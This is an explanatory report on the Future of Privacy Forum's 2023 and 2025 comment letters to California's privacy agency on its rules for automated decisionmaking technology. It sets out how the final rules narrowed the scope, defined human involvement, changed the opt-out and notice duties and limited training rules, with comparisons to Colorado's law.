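# The Future of Privacy Forum's comments on California's automated decision-making rules

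## The rulemaking and FPF's two letters

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) is a 2018 state law that gives Californians rights over the personal information businesses hold about them. In November 2020 voters passed Proposition 24, which amended the law and created a regulator for it, the California Privacy Protection Agency ("the Agency", also known as CalPrivacy since September 2025). Between 2023 and 2025 the Agency wrote a large package of rules under the CCPA. The rules that drew the most attention cover automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), defined in the final rules as technology that replaces human judgment in a decision. Others require some businesses to audit their cybersecurity and to conduct risk assessments, which weigh the benefits of a data use against its risks to consumers' privacy.

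The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a US privacy non-profit, sent the Agency two letters about these rules. It sent the first in March 2023, before any draft existed, and the second in February 2025, about the draft the Agency had formally proposed in November 2024. The final rules took effect on January 1, 2026, and contain much of what FPF asked for in its second letter. Other commenters had asked for some of the same things, so the overlap alone does not show that FPF influenced the rules.

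### What the law told the Agency to regulate

The Attorney General wrote the first CCPA regulations, and rulemaking power passed to the Agency in April 2022, according to FPF's October 2025 issue brief on the final rules, *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits* (Francis and Gluck, 2025). The statute requires the Agency to issue rules giving consumers rights of access and opt-out when a business uses ADMT. A business's response to an access request must include "meaningful information about the logic involved" and a description of the likely outcome for that consumer. Under a separate provision, businesses whose handling of personal information poses a significant risk to consumers' privacy or security must perform a cybersecurity audit every year and regularly submit risk assessments to the Agency. The statute also leaves the Agency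 to decide when audits are due, what they cover and how to ensure they are thorough and independent, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024).

The statute does not define ADMT or say how much of a decision the software has to make before the rules apply. Much of the later dispute was about that gap. One letter of February 19, 2025, which the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) published among the comments it received, argued that "automated decisionmaking" is a term of art from European privacy law, where it refers to decisions based solely on automated processing. On this view, the Agency had no power over decisions that people make with the help of software. The letter added that the phrase appears once in a ballot initiative of more than 20,000 words, and not at all in the materials the state sent to voters.

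The California Privacy Protection Agency rejected this reading in *FSOR Appendix B*, a table of replies to comments, where it answered that the law does not confine its power to "solely" automated decisions. The statute's wording gives the Agency some support. It refers to ADMT "including profiling" and defines profiling as any form of automated processing that evaluates certain personal aspects of someone, without requiring that no human be involved. The argument about voters' intentions is harder to answer from the text, but the Agency did not end up needing its broadest power, because the final definition covers only decisions made without human involvement.

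FPF stayed out of the dispute over authority in both letters. In 2023, however, it asked the Agency to clarify whether the provision creates a free-standing right to opt out of automated decisions or only directs the Agency to explain how the CCPA's existing opt-out rights apply to them. FPF framed its recommendations to work under either reading.

### From invitation to final rules

A California agency needs authority from a statute before it can make rules. It then publishes a proposed text with an Initial Statement of Reasons and takes public comment, in this case for nominally 45 days. If it makes substantial changes to the text, it must reopen comments for at least 15 days, according to the *California Rulemaking Process Overview Chart*. Finally, it submits the final text, any outside materials it relied on, and a Final Statement of Reasons that summarizes and responds to the comments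 to the Office of Administrative Law. That office reviews regulations before they become binding.

Before the formal process began, the California Privacy Protection Agency asked in February 2023 for views on the subjects it meant to regulate, and in May 2024 it held three public sessions on early drafts. Most of the dates below come from the Agency's official page on the rulemaking, *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*.

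| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 10, 2023 | The Agency invites preliminary comments |
| March 27, 2023 | Preliminary comments close; FPF files its first letter |
| May 2024 | Public sessions in Los Angeles, Fresno and a third venue |
| November 22, 2024 | The Agency formally proposes a text and opens the 45-day comment period |
| January 14, 2025 | First public hearing, on the original closing date for comments |
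| February 19, 2025 | Second hearing; extended comment period closes; FPF files its second letter |
| May 1, 2025 | The Agency's board votes to revise the text |
| May 9 to June 2, 2025 | Second comment period, on the revisions |
| July 24, 2025 | The board adopts the rules |
| September 22, 2025 | The Office of Administrative Law approves them |
| January 1, 2026 | The rules take effect |
| January 1, 2027 | Businesses that use ADMT for significant decisions must comply with the ADMT duties |

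The five-week extension in early 2025 followed the Los Angeles wildfires. FPF's second letter is dated the day of the new deadline, so it would have been late without the extension. The board voted unanimously in both May (Mondaq, *California Privacy Protection Agency Opens Formal Comment Period on Revised Proposed Regulations*, 2025) and July (Data Privacy + Security Insider, *New Updates to CCPA Regulations*, 2025). The Agency made no further substantive changes after reading the second round of comments, so the May revision is the text to compare with FPF's requests.

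When the Office of Administrative Law approved the regulations, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* announced the extra year to comply with the ADMT rules and staggered dates for audits and risk assessments. In June 2026, the Agency's page still described the rulemaking as complete and gave the effective date as January 1, 2026.

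### Why the Agency cut the draft back in May 2025

Business groups criticized the November 2024 draft as too broad. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, said the draft exceeded the Agency's authority and conflicted with the Legislature's and Governor's efforts to strike a balance on ADMT. On the last day for comments, members of the California Legislature also raised concerns, chiefly about the provisions on ADMT and artificial intelligence, and reminded the board that they had considered many AI bills in 2024 (*Public Comment on ADMT Regulations*, 2025).

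The Agency also faced dissent from board member Alastair Mactaggart, the main advocate and drafter of Proposition 24. The letter that criticized the Agency's reading of the statute quotes him telling colleagues in November 2024 that "we should focus on our privacy mandate".

The Agency mentioned Governor Gavin Newsom in its replies to the second round of comments. When a commenter objected that the revised ADMT definition still went beyond the statute, the Agency answered that its requirements "align with efforts by Governor Newsom and the Legislature". It also said twice that it looked forward to working with both on future policy. So the Agency wanted the public to see its rules as compatible with the Governor's position. But it wrote these replies after the revision, so they cannot show how much his position influenced the text.

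In its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the California Privacy Protection Agency says it narrowed the ADMT definition in response to public comments that recommended bringing it closer to other jurisdictions' rules. It also repeatedly gives a second reason, to simplify implementation for businesses "at this time". The qualifier seems deliberate, since the Agency adds that it may revisit the definitions of ADMT and of a significant decision (a decision on a listed matter such as a loan or a job) in later rulemakings. In its May 2025 notice, the Agency added Colorado's privacy regulations and employment rules from California's Civil Rights Council to the materials it relied on. Both of FPF's letters recommend Colorado's regulations as a model.

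Privacy and consumer advocates criticized the same revision. In the *Coalition Comment to the CPPA on Rulemaking* (2025), published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the signatories said they were "deeply disappointed at the substantial weakening of the proposed regulations".

Cost was the other pressure, and here the Agency published figures. Its estimate of the direct cost to businesses over ten years fell from $9.725 billion for the November 2024 draft to $4.835 billion for the final rules. It is tempting to treat that as a measure of how much the rules shrank, but several different things went into it:

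- The Agency dropped some documentation and reporting duties for cybersecurity audits, and estimated that an audit would take 25% fewer hours as a result.
- It changed an assumption about audits. The first estimate gave a 30% reduction in hours only to businesses that already used a cybersecurity framework. The second gave it to every business, on the ground that existing law already requires reasonable security. This lowered the estimate without changing any duty.
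- It cut the contents of risk assessments, for an estimated 10% saving in hours, and stopped requiring them for behavioral advertising, which removed 2% of the firms.
- It narrowed the ADMT rules so that they would apply to about 10% of the businesses in its count, or 5,233 firms.
- It deleted several smaller provisions elsewhere in the CCPA regulations, for a saving of more than $51.6 million.

Audits make up 71% of the remaining cost, about $3.44 billion. The ADMT rules drew most of the political attention but account for only 9%, or $448 million.

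The estimate of ten-year benefits, by contrast, rose from $186 billion to $282 billion, even though the Agency expected slower gains at first because it was phasing in the audits. All of these benefits are avoided losses to cybercrime, which the Agency attributed only to the audits and risk assessments. It put no dollar value on being able to refuse an automated decision or find out how it was made. The calculation could therefore show that a narrower ADMT rule cost less, but not what consumers lost by it.

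### FPF and its letters

FPF describes itself as a non-profit that advances "privacy leadership, scholarship, and principled data practices in support of emerging technologies". Its main office is in Washington, DC, and it works with colleagues in Brussels, Singapore and Tel Aviv, according to its letter to the Agency during an earlier rulemaking (Future of Privacy Forum, 2021). In the same footnote to both letters on the present rules, FPF states that the opinions in them "do not necessarily reflect the views of FPF's supporters or Advisory Board", without naming the supporters. Given this disclaimer, neither letter is evidence of what any particular company or donor wanted from California.

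FPF has two known written filings in this rulemaking. Keir Lamont, then FPF's director for U.S. legislation, signed the first, the Future of Privacy Forum (2023) letter of March 27, 2023. There was no draft to comment on yet, so FPF recommended priorities for the future rules. It said they should protect individual privacy interests, make the new consumer rights effective in practice, and be clear both to people subject to automated decisions and to organizations trying to comply. It also wanted the rules to promote interoperability, meaning that they would fit other jurisdictions' laws well enough for one compliance effort to serve several. FPF ranked this aim below the others, asking for it only "where consistent with the above goals".

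The body of the 2023 letter covers automated decisions and risk assessments but has no section on cybersecurity audits. It discusses discrimination at length. FPF wrote that civil rights laws had struggled to keep pace with automated systems, and that people suffer concrete harms, such as lost jobs and schooling, when those systems reproduce human bias.

Lamont signed the second letter too, this time with Jordan Francis, a policy counsel at FPF. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Comments on CPPA Draft Regulations* (2025) addresses specific wording in the November 2024 draft. Its stated purpose is to strengthen the rules "by reducing ambiguity and supporting interoperability" with other leading US privacy regimes "where practicable". FPF's summary of the filing, *FPF Submits Comments to the California Privacy Protection Agency on Proposed Rulemaking*, lists ten recommendations. Six concern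 ADMT, two concern risk assessments, and the other two concern who should certify a cybersecurity audit and how businesses should give privacy notices in virtual reality. An appendix compares the draft's risk assessments with those under Colorado's privacy regulations and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

FPF's 2023 letter listed effective consumer rights first, but the 2025 letter does not include them among its stated aims. The stage of the process explains much of this difference, though FPF's emphasis may also have changed. FPF was offering principles in response to an open invitation in 2023 and suggesting edits to a draft text in 2025. It did not ask for lighter rules across the board. On the central question of how much influence a system must have over a decision, FPF warned that a standard limited to solely automated decisions could let high-risk uses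 escape regulation, and it asked the Agency to explain its proposed standard better.

### How the Agency answers comments

The Agency must answer the comments it receives, but it does not reply to each commenter individually. It sorts the comments by section of the rules, summarizes similar ones together, and prints its response beside each summary. It identifies commenters by number instead of name. Appendix A to the Final Statement of Reasons covers comments on the November 2024 draft, the round in which FPF took part, and Appendix B covers those on the May 2025 revision. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *July 24, 2025 Board Meeting* (2025) shows that the board had Appendix A among its papers when it adopted the rules. Francis and Gluck cite Appendix A for the Agency's denial that it had exceeded its statutory mandate.

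In its replies in Appendix B, the Agency generally concedes little, even where it has changed the rules. Two commenters welcomed its deletion of the definition of artificial intelligence, which they thought had made the rules too broad. The Agency thanked them for their support but denied that the earlier text had overreached. It said it had removed the references, "exercising its discretion", to simplify implementation.

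The Agency occasionally reports an edit in its replies. Several commenters worried that the phrase "ADMT includes profiling" would cover profiling that doesn't make decisions. The Agency disagreed and said further clarification was unnecessary, but it also reported adding words that limit the phrase to profiling that replaces or substantially replaces human decisionmaking. The Final Statement of Reasons classifies the addition as non-substantial.

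A reply can show that the Agency considered an argument and whether it accepted it. But when several organizations made the same argument, one reply covers them all, so readers cannot tell whose letter, if anyone's, persuaded the Agency.

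## Which systems and decisions the rules cover

Two definitions determine whether a business has duties under the ADMT rules. One sets how much of a decision the technology must make, and the other lists the decisions that count as significant. FPF asked for changes to both in its 2025 letter. The Agency narrowed both that May, in most respects further than FPF had asked.

### What FPF proposed in 2023

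The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2023) pointed out before any draft existed that "automated decisionmaking", taken literally, includes loading a website or checking spelling. FPF thought a right to an alternative process for such operations would often be impractical and would do nothing for privacy. It recommended limiting the rules to automated decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects", against which Article 22 of the GDPR gives people extra protection. Privacy laws in Virginia, Colorado and Connecticut already used the same phrase and tied it to listed matters such as loans, housing, insurance and jobs.

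FPF wanted people to keep their opt-out rights when human involvement in a decision is little more than a "rubber stamp". It proposed that human involvement should exempt a decision from the rules only if the person considers the available data and has both the authority and the competence to change the outcome. As an example, it cited a Portuguese university that used proctoring software to score how likely students were to have cheated in exams. Professors decided whether to investigate and whether to void the exam, but Portugal's data protection authority found in 2021 that the decisions were fully automated, mainly because the professors had no criteria for judging the scores and might end up routinely approving them.

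FPF also pointed the Agency to the regulations under the Colorado Privacy Act, which sort automated processing into three grades:

- **Solely automated:** no person reviews or intervenes.
- **Human reviewed:** a person looks at the result but gives it no meaningful consideration.
- **Human involved:** a person meaningfully considers the data or the output and has authority to change or influence the outcome.

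A Colorado business may refuse an opt-out request in the human-involved grade if it makes certain disclosures. The other two grades have no such exception.

FPF's last request on scope was about "pipeline" decisions, its term for automated steps that precede a final decision and contribute substantially to it. It suggested that rights could extend to software that scores résumés or predicts an applicant's success, even if someone else makes the job offer. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with the test for human involvement. If a recruiter studies every file carefully, the hiring decision isn't automated, but the scoring that fed into it is. FPF did not say which principle should take precedence.

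### From "key factor" to "human involvement"

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text (CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations)* (2024), the November 2024 draft, defined ADMT as any technology that uses personal information to carry out a decision, replace a human decisionmaker or "substantially facilitate" a human's decision. Technology substantially facilitated a decision if it supplied "a key factor" in it. The draft's one example was a score that a human reviewer uses as "a primary factor". The Agency did not explain how a business should tell a key or primary factor from an ordinary one.

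That omission was FPF's main complaint about the definition. The Future of Privacy Forum (2025) described a range of influence that systems can have on decisions. At the low end, a system turns data into one metric among many that a qualified person weighs. At the high end, software decides with little or no opportunity for human input. FPF argued that a threshold near either end does harm. Rules limited to "solely" automated decisions could miss high-risk uses, while rules covering any system that is a "factor" could lead businesses to give up useful tools. Businesses may also stop involving qualified people, because the same duties would apply with or without them.

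FPF asked the Agency to define "key factor" more fully or give more examples, not to abandon the term. It cited New York City's rule on hiring software as an example of a regulator trying to draw a narrow line. That rule applies when an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors.

The Agency deleted the phrase instead. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), a technology counts as ADMT if it runs computations on personal information and takes over human decisionmaking, either fully or by "substantially" replacing it. A business substantially replaces it by using the output to make a decision "without human involvement". For a decision to have human involvement, the reviewer must meet three conditions:

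1. The reviewer knows how to interpret the output and use it in making the decision.
2. The reviewer analyzes the output, together with other information relevant to the decision.
3. The reviewer has authority to make or change the decision on the strength of that analysis.

This is much narrower than the draft, and it resembles FPF's 2023 proposal far more than its 2025 one. The three conditions correspond almost one for one to the competence, consideration of data and authority that FPF listed in its 2023 letter. But Colorado's regulations contain two of them, and the Agency added those regulations to its record when it made the change, so the similarity doesn't show that the Agency got the idea from FPF.

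The final standard is also a little wider than the "solely automated" threshold FPF warned about, because a person who approves results without examining them does not count as involved. But FPF's warning still applies to software that heavily influences a reviewer who does examine the results, since the final rules dropped the draft's coverage of that use.

### One hundred job applicants

Suppose an employer uses software to score 100 job applicants from their personal information, and 60 are rejected. Whether each standard covers this use of the software depends on what happens between the score and the rejection.

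| What the employer does | November 2024 draft | Final rules | FPF's 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software rejects 60 applicants unaided | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A recruiter reads each file and takes the score into account | Covered if the score is a "key factor" | Not covered if the recruiter meets all three conditions | Hiring decision not automated; scoring possibly covered as a "pipeline" decision |
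| A recruiter approves the 60 rejections without opening a file | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The standards differ only for the recruiter who reads the files. Suppose she goes through all 100 and rejects exactly the 60 that the software ranked lowest. Under the draft, that match would be good evidence that the score was a key factor. Under the final rules, the match alone doesn't show whether the employer used ADMT. The employer has not used it if she understood the score, examined it alongside the rest of each file and was free to decide otherwise. If she looked only at the scores and ignored the résumés, she failed the second condition, and the employer has used ADMT.

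Business commenters on the May 2025 revision worried that a duty to review "relevant" information could be impossible to meet, and proposed "necessary" instead. The California Privacy Protection Agency kept "relevant" but replied that the reviewer need not examine "all" information. Other commenters feared hasty reviews, and the agency told them that analyzing an output includes devoting the time and resources the task needs. The agency did not specify in either reply whether thirty seconds per file would be enough for an employer to comply.

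### Which decisions count as significant

The draft defined a significant decision as one that results in "access to, or the provision or denial of" a listed good or service. FPF objected to the words "access to". It counted 16 state privacy laws that let people opt out of profiling. All of them used "provision or denial" and mentioned access only for essential goods or basic necessities. FPF argued that the extra words, read literally, could cover software that affects people's lives only remotely, such as a system that manages an internet provider's traffic or one that plans car trips. It also argued that "access to" was superfluous if it meant the same thing as "provision or denial". FPF asked the Agency to remove the phrase or explain it.

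The Agency removed "access to" and also deleted three subjects: insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services such as groceries and fuel. FPF's 2025 letter had not asked for any of those deletions. In 2023, FPF had named insurance, along with hiring and tenant screening, as an area where automated decisions pose greater risks. All three subjects also appear in the standard list that FPF quoted from other states' laws, so deleting them moved California further from those laws, although removing "access to" brought it closer.

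In its Final Statement of Reasons, the California Privacy Protection Agency attributes all four deletions to its general aim of simplifying implementation for businesses. In that explanation, it does not mention the phrase's ambiguity or the other states' wording. It says the revised definition as a whole is consistent with the GDPR and the Colorado Privacy Act, but that claim fits the "provision or denial" wording better than it fits the shortened list.

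Five subjects remain: financial or lending services, housing, education, employment and contracting, and healthcare. The Agency also settled some cases at the edges:

- Advertising to a consumer is never a significant decision.
- "Housing" includes places where people sleep temporarily, but a system that grants or refuses a place solely on vacancy and payment is outside the rules. Without this exclusion, an ordinary online booking system might have been inside them.
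- Education decisions are admissions, the award of credentials, and suspension or expulsion.
- Allocating work counts only for employees. As the text reads, software that assigns jobs to independent contractors is outside this part of the definition, while software that sets their pay per assignment can be inside it.

One commenter wanted decisions about contract work left out altogether. The California Privacy Protection Agency refused, because the CCPA itself protects independent contractors.

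The final rules also narrowed the ADMT duties to significant decisions, in line with FPF's 2023 advice to regulate only decisions with significant effects. The draft had extended these duties to some model training and to some profiling that led to no such decision, including profiling of workers and students and profiling for behavioral advertising. FPF had not pressed this point again in 2025. Its second letter instead described a forward-looking right to opt out of "extensive profiling" as consistent with the CCPA's general approach.

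### Exempt technologies

The draft already listed technologies that are presumptively not ADMT, although FPF's October 2025 issue brief on the final rules describes the list as an addition. The list named 14 everyday tools, including firewalls, spam filters, spellcheckers, calculators and spreadsheets, and ended with "or similar technologies". The draft used two examples to show the limits of the exemption. A manager who totals colleagues' evaluation scores in a spreadsheet before choosing whom to promote is only organizing human judgments. A business that runs a regression on its best managers' personal information, then promotes the junior employees who share their traits, is using ADMT.

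FPF supported the list and wanted it longer. The 2025 letter took its suggestions from the AI law that Colorado enacted in 2024, a separate statute from the Colorado Privacy Act. FPF proposed a general exemption for systems that perform "a narrow procedural task" or detect departures from past patterns of decisions, provided they don't replace or influence a completed human assessment without sufficient review. It also suggested exempting three specific uses:

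- anti-fraud technology that does not use facial recognition
- cybersecurity tools
- chatbots that give information or recommendations under a policy against discriminatory or harmful content.

On security, FPF said businesses could not tell whether a tool such as keyword filtering qualified as a "similar" technology.

The final rules include none of these exemptions. They still list the same 14 tools, but the Agency cut "or similar technologies" and both spreadsheet examples. It also refused commenters' request to add "search term software", which recruiters use to narrow a pool of candidates. The Agency said the term was unclear and that such software should be covered if it made hiring decisions by itself.

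The list of exempt tools changes very little, because each tool is exempt only "provided that" it does not replace human decisionmaking, and a tool that doesn't replace human decisionmaking is not ADMT to begin with. Commenters complained that this condition defeated the purpose of the exemption. The California Privacy Protection Agency answered that without the condition, businesses could evade the rules by making significant decisions with a listed tool.

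The narrower definition of ADMT excludes some of the systems FPF wanted to exempt, even without the exemption it proposed. The rules do not cover a chatbot that only answers questions about a loan, because it makes no decisions. They do cover a fraud filter that rejects loan applications with no human involvement, though FPF's exemption would have excluded it.

### Colorado replaced its AI law in 2026

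The Colorado statute that FPF had used as a model never took effect in its original form. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that cited it as an example of "excessive State regulation", according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A large AI developer challenged the statute's constitutionality in April 2026, and the US Department of Justice intervened in support of the challenge. Governor Jared Polis approved a replacement on May 14, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). Colorado's new duties begin on January 1, 2027, the same day businesses must comply with California's ADMT duties. In August, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) still gave that date for Colorado.

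ZwillGen, another law firm, describes what remains as a transparency regime with some consumer rights "in the vein of" California's rules. The two states now share the term ADMT, and both exemption lists include the same 14 tools, although Colorado exempts spreadsheets only if they need human analysis and don't use machine learning. The thresholds are quite different. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the main duties apply when ADMT "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. The recruiter who reads every file but lets the score sway her would probably bring her employer under Colorado's law, but not under California's ADMT rules.

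Colorado also uses human review for a different purpose. In California, adequate review before the decision takes the business out of the ADMT rules, while Colorado lets a person who receives an adverse decision ask for "meaningful human review" afterwards, to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training and must not "default to the system output". California's three conditions don't include an equivalent of that last requirement.

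The new Colorado law covers insurance and decisions about "access to" its listed subjects, both of which California dropped. It also keeps versions of most of the exemptions FPF recommended, for narrow procedural tasks, fraud prevention, cybersecurity and chatbots. These exemptions matter more in Colorado than in California because Colorado's law has a lower threshold and would otherwise cover many more tools. For an employer operating in both states, the rules are much less interoperable than FPF wanted, although the Agency gave interoperability as a reason for its revision.

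### The dispute over the narrower scope

Business groups had two main objections to the draft's scope. CalChamber argued that it conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions, and many businesses feared that it would cover routine software. Some welcomed the revised definition as a workable threshold that focuses on systems operating without a person. Others wanted it narrowed further, saying it could still cover decades-old tools that track safety metrics or determine who qualifies for a routine bonus. Some of them proposed covering only systems that use machine learning to make final decisions.

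Consumer advocates, including the coalition whose letter EPIC published, thought the Agency had already cut too much. After the July vote, Consumer Watchdog worried that companies would claim a human was in control when a person was "signing off on hundreds of automated decisions a day". It quoted the draft's wording, "substantially facilitate", as the final standard, but its concern applies to the final text too. Commenters on the revision said businesses had used token human involvement to avoid New York City's law on hiring software. FPF had suggested that law in 2023 as a resource for employment decisions.

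The California Privacy Protection Agency replied that a business "cannot self-certify out of coverage" and that using ADMT without meeting the duties would violate the CCPA. That is a good answer to Consumer Watchdog as far as the text goes, because someone who signs off on hundreds of decisions without analyzing them does not satisfy the second condition. Enforcement is more doubtful, because the business first judges whether its own reviewers are adequate, and if it decides they are, it sends no ADMT notice. A rejected applicant may then never learn that there was a score to complain about.

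Other commenters noted that people tend to over-rely on automated recommendations (automation bias), so a reviewer can meet all three conditions and still defer to the software. Better enforcement would not solve this problem. These commenters wanted the Agency to guarantee reviewers enough time and resources and a thorough description of the software's logic. Some wanted the rules to cover any system that assists a human decision. The Agency answered that its test already implies adequate time and that other laws prohibit discrimination. But discrimination is only one way a decision can go wrong. The conditions concern what reviewers know, examine and have the power to do. None of them measures how far the score determines the result, which the draft's "key factor" standard was an attempt to measure.

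In its 2025 letter, however, FPF argued that a business has less reason to employ a competent reviewer if the same duties apply with or without one. The final rules give businesses a strong reason to employ one, because real review removes the ADMT duties entirely. Whether applicants benefit depends on how often reviewers disagree with the software, which the Agency did not make part of the test.

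The Agency said it chose to address decisions without human involvement first because they are "a higher-risk use". Its explanation of the revised definition cites no evidence comparing these decisions with ones in which people review a score. At the July vote, board member Alastair Mactaggart said of the text, "We can always come back and reevaluate it", according to the IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules*.

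## Notices, opt-outs and the training of models

From January 1, 2027, a business that uses ADMT for a significant decision must tell people beforehand, let them opt out unless an exception applies, and explain the decision to anyone who asks. The November 2024 draft would also have let people opt out of having their personal information used to train many systems. The Agency dropped that right in May 2025. FPF's question about retraining therefore no longer matters for the ADMT rules, but the change did not settle whether a trained model contains personal information.

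### The notice before use

The National Law Review says a business must give a "Pre-use Notice" at or before the point where it collects the data. The notice must explain:

- the specific purpose of the ADMT
- the right to opt out or to appeal to a human reviewer
- the right to get information about the ADMT
- how the technology processes personal information, including the relevant categories of data
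- how far its output drives the decision, and what happens instead if the person opts out.

A business that relies on an exception to the opt-out right must also identify the exception, according to *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*, a guide by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims.

In its May 2025 revision, the California Privacy Protection Agency let businesses merge this notice with the Notice at Collection, which the CCPA already requires when a business gathers personal information. Businesses then have one fewer document to write, though people may be less likely to see the part about ADMT. The Agency also added guidance on describing the purpose in "non-generic terms" and on explaining how the business would decide about someone who opts out. Without that explanation, people could not compare the software with the alternative.

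### Opting out or appealing

Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's November 2024 draft, *Proposed Text of Regulations*, a person can opt out by directing a business not to use ADMT "with respect to the consumer". Businesses must offer at least two ways to opt out, such as an online form, a phone number, email or mail.

A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to change the outcome, according to the legal blog Privacy World's *California Privacy Agency Rolls Out New Regulations and Approves $1.35 Million Penalty* (2025). A lender, for example, can choose which of the two to offer. Borrowers who opt out never receive an automated decision, while those with only a right of appeal must wait until the software refuses the loan before they can object. The appeal may be more useful to a borrower who sees nothing wrong until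 the loan is refused.

Two more exceptions apply if certain conditions are met. One covers decisions about admitting students or hiring workers, and the other covers decisions about assigning work or setting pay. A job applicant may therefore receive a notice about the software but have no right to opt out of its use.

The Agency removed another of the draft's exceptions, which covered security, fraud prevention and safety. A lender whose fraud filter rejects applications without human involvement must now offer an opt-out or a human appeal. Under FPF's proposed exemption for anti-fraud tools, most such lenders would not have had to offer either.

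### Learning how the business decided

On request, a business must explain the logic of the ADMT and how the ADMT processed the person's information to produce an output about them. According to Privacy World's summary, the business must also disclose the outcome and the role people played in reaching it. Consumer Reports (2025), a consumer organization, called the outcome "essential information for affected individuals" and said the earlier draft had been ambiguous about it, but was disappointed by the revision overall.

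The Agency also deleted a duty to notify people of adverse significant decisions. An applicant rejected two months after skimming the Pre-use Notice will have to remember that software was involved and ask about it, so the right to an explanation is most useful to people who read notices carefully.

In its 2023 letter, the Future of Privacy Forum recommended that businesses tell people which categories of data they used, which factors led to the decision and the main reasons for it. It thought algorithms and source code would be hard for most people to interpret and would often involve trade secrets. The final rules largely follow this approach. The Pre-use Notice covers data categories, and the access response covers how the system used a person's data to produce its output.

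The match on "main reasons" is weaker. Suppose a lender tells a rejected borrower that its model combined her income, debts and payment history into a score of 540, and that it refuses anyone below 600. That describes the logic, the output and the outcome, but she would not learn that two missed payments lowered her score the most, which she would need to know to contest the decision or improve her chances. The final duties seem to allow this vaguer explanation.

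FPF also pointed the Agency to two sets of guidance. Guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, call for a business to explain why it considers each category of data relevant. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends that an AI system express the limits of its knowledge. California's notice and access duties include neither. For example, a lender has to explain how its model uses a postal code, but not why the postal code is relevant.

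To make access more equal, FPF suggested that the Agency could require businesses to offer access rights in languages other than English, make their websites accessible, and accept and answer requests on paper for people without broadband. The final rules go a little way toward the last suggestion by letting a business offer phone or mail as one of its opt-out methods. But FPF was concerned with requests for information and the replies to them, and a business can meet the requirement for two opt-out methods with an online form and an email address. When the Agency revised the notice, opt-out and access sections, it added nothing on languages, web accessibility or paper forms, so people who need them must rely on the CCPA's general rules for notices and requests.

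The California Privacy Protection Agency allows businesses to leave trade secrets out of both the Pre-use Notice and the access response, along with certain information about security, fraud prevention and safety. This fits FPF's view that people don't need source code. It also gives a business some room to call an awkward explanation a trade secret, and the person asking has no easy way to check. A business that withheld everything on this ground would still have to square that with the statute's requirement to provide meaningful information about the logic behind its automated decisions.

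### Training systems "capable of" making decisions

FPF wrote its first letter before the Agency had proposed any rule on training. An early Agency draft from November 2023 listed the use of personal information to train ADMT among the activities people might opt out of, but marked it as an option for the board to discuss, according to Covington's *CPPA Releases Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2023). The formal proposal covered training by November 2024. It would have required a business to conduct a risk assessment before using personal information to train ADMT or artificial intelligence "capable of being used" for any of five purposes, and to offer an opt-out for four of them.

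| Purpose of the trained system | November 2024 draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Significant decisions | Risk assessment and opt-out | Risk assessment if the business intends this use |
| Establishing individual identity | Risk assessment and opt-out | Risk assessment for technology intended to verify identity |
| Physical or biological identification or profiling | Risk assessment and opt-out | Risk assessment if the business intends this use |
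| Generating deepfakes | Risk assessment and opt-out | Removed from the list |
| Operating generative models, such as large language models | Risk assessment only | Removed from the list |

In its 2025 letter, the Future of Privacy Forum objected to the words "capable of". Many systems could plausibly serve purposes they were not designed for and are unfit for. A chatbot or a spreadsheet could arguably produce hiring decisions if a later user used it that way. FPF compared such systems to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. An employer is "capable" of using one to decide whom to hire, promote or fire, but no regulator treats it as an employment tool. FPF warned that developers would have to assess every possible misuse by unknown third parties before they built anything, and that these assessments would have little to do with actual risks.

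The Magic 8 Ball comparison is an effective criticism of the word "capable", but it exaggerates the rule's reach. The draft applied only when a business used consumers' personal information to train a system, and a Magic 8 Ball isn't trained on data. Chatbots are a more serious example, because a developer can train one on millions of people's data without knowing whether a customer will use it to answer questions about store hours or to screen tenants. This uncertainty is also the best argument for the broader wording, because by the time a customer starts screening tenants, the developer has already used the data.

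FPF suggested limiting the rule to systems "intended" for the listed purposes. If the Agency found that too strict, FPF suggested covering "reasonably likely" or "reasonably foreseeable" uses instead. FPF admitted that a business would still have to make a subjective judgment under these alternatives, but said the business could concentrate on likely applications.

The Agency chose the narrowest of the three standards FPF offered. In the final rules, the training trigger in section 7150(b)(6) "now includes an intent standard", according to the Final Statement of Reasons. For example, a developer might train a customer-service chatbot on personal information and forbid customers by contract to use it for hiring, but one customer screens applicants with it anyway. The draft would have covered the training because the chatbot could be used to screen applicants. A "reasonably foreseeable" standard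 might have covered it too, if developers knew that customers often ignored such terms. Under an intent standard, the developer has a good case that the trigger doesn't apply.

The Agency removed generative models and deepfakes from the list, which FPF had not requested, when it deleted every reference to artificial intelligence. As a result, a company no longer needs a risk assessment just because it trains a general-purpose language model. It may still need one if it intends the model for a purpose that remains on the list, or if it handles personal information in another way that requires an assessment.

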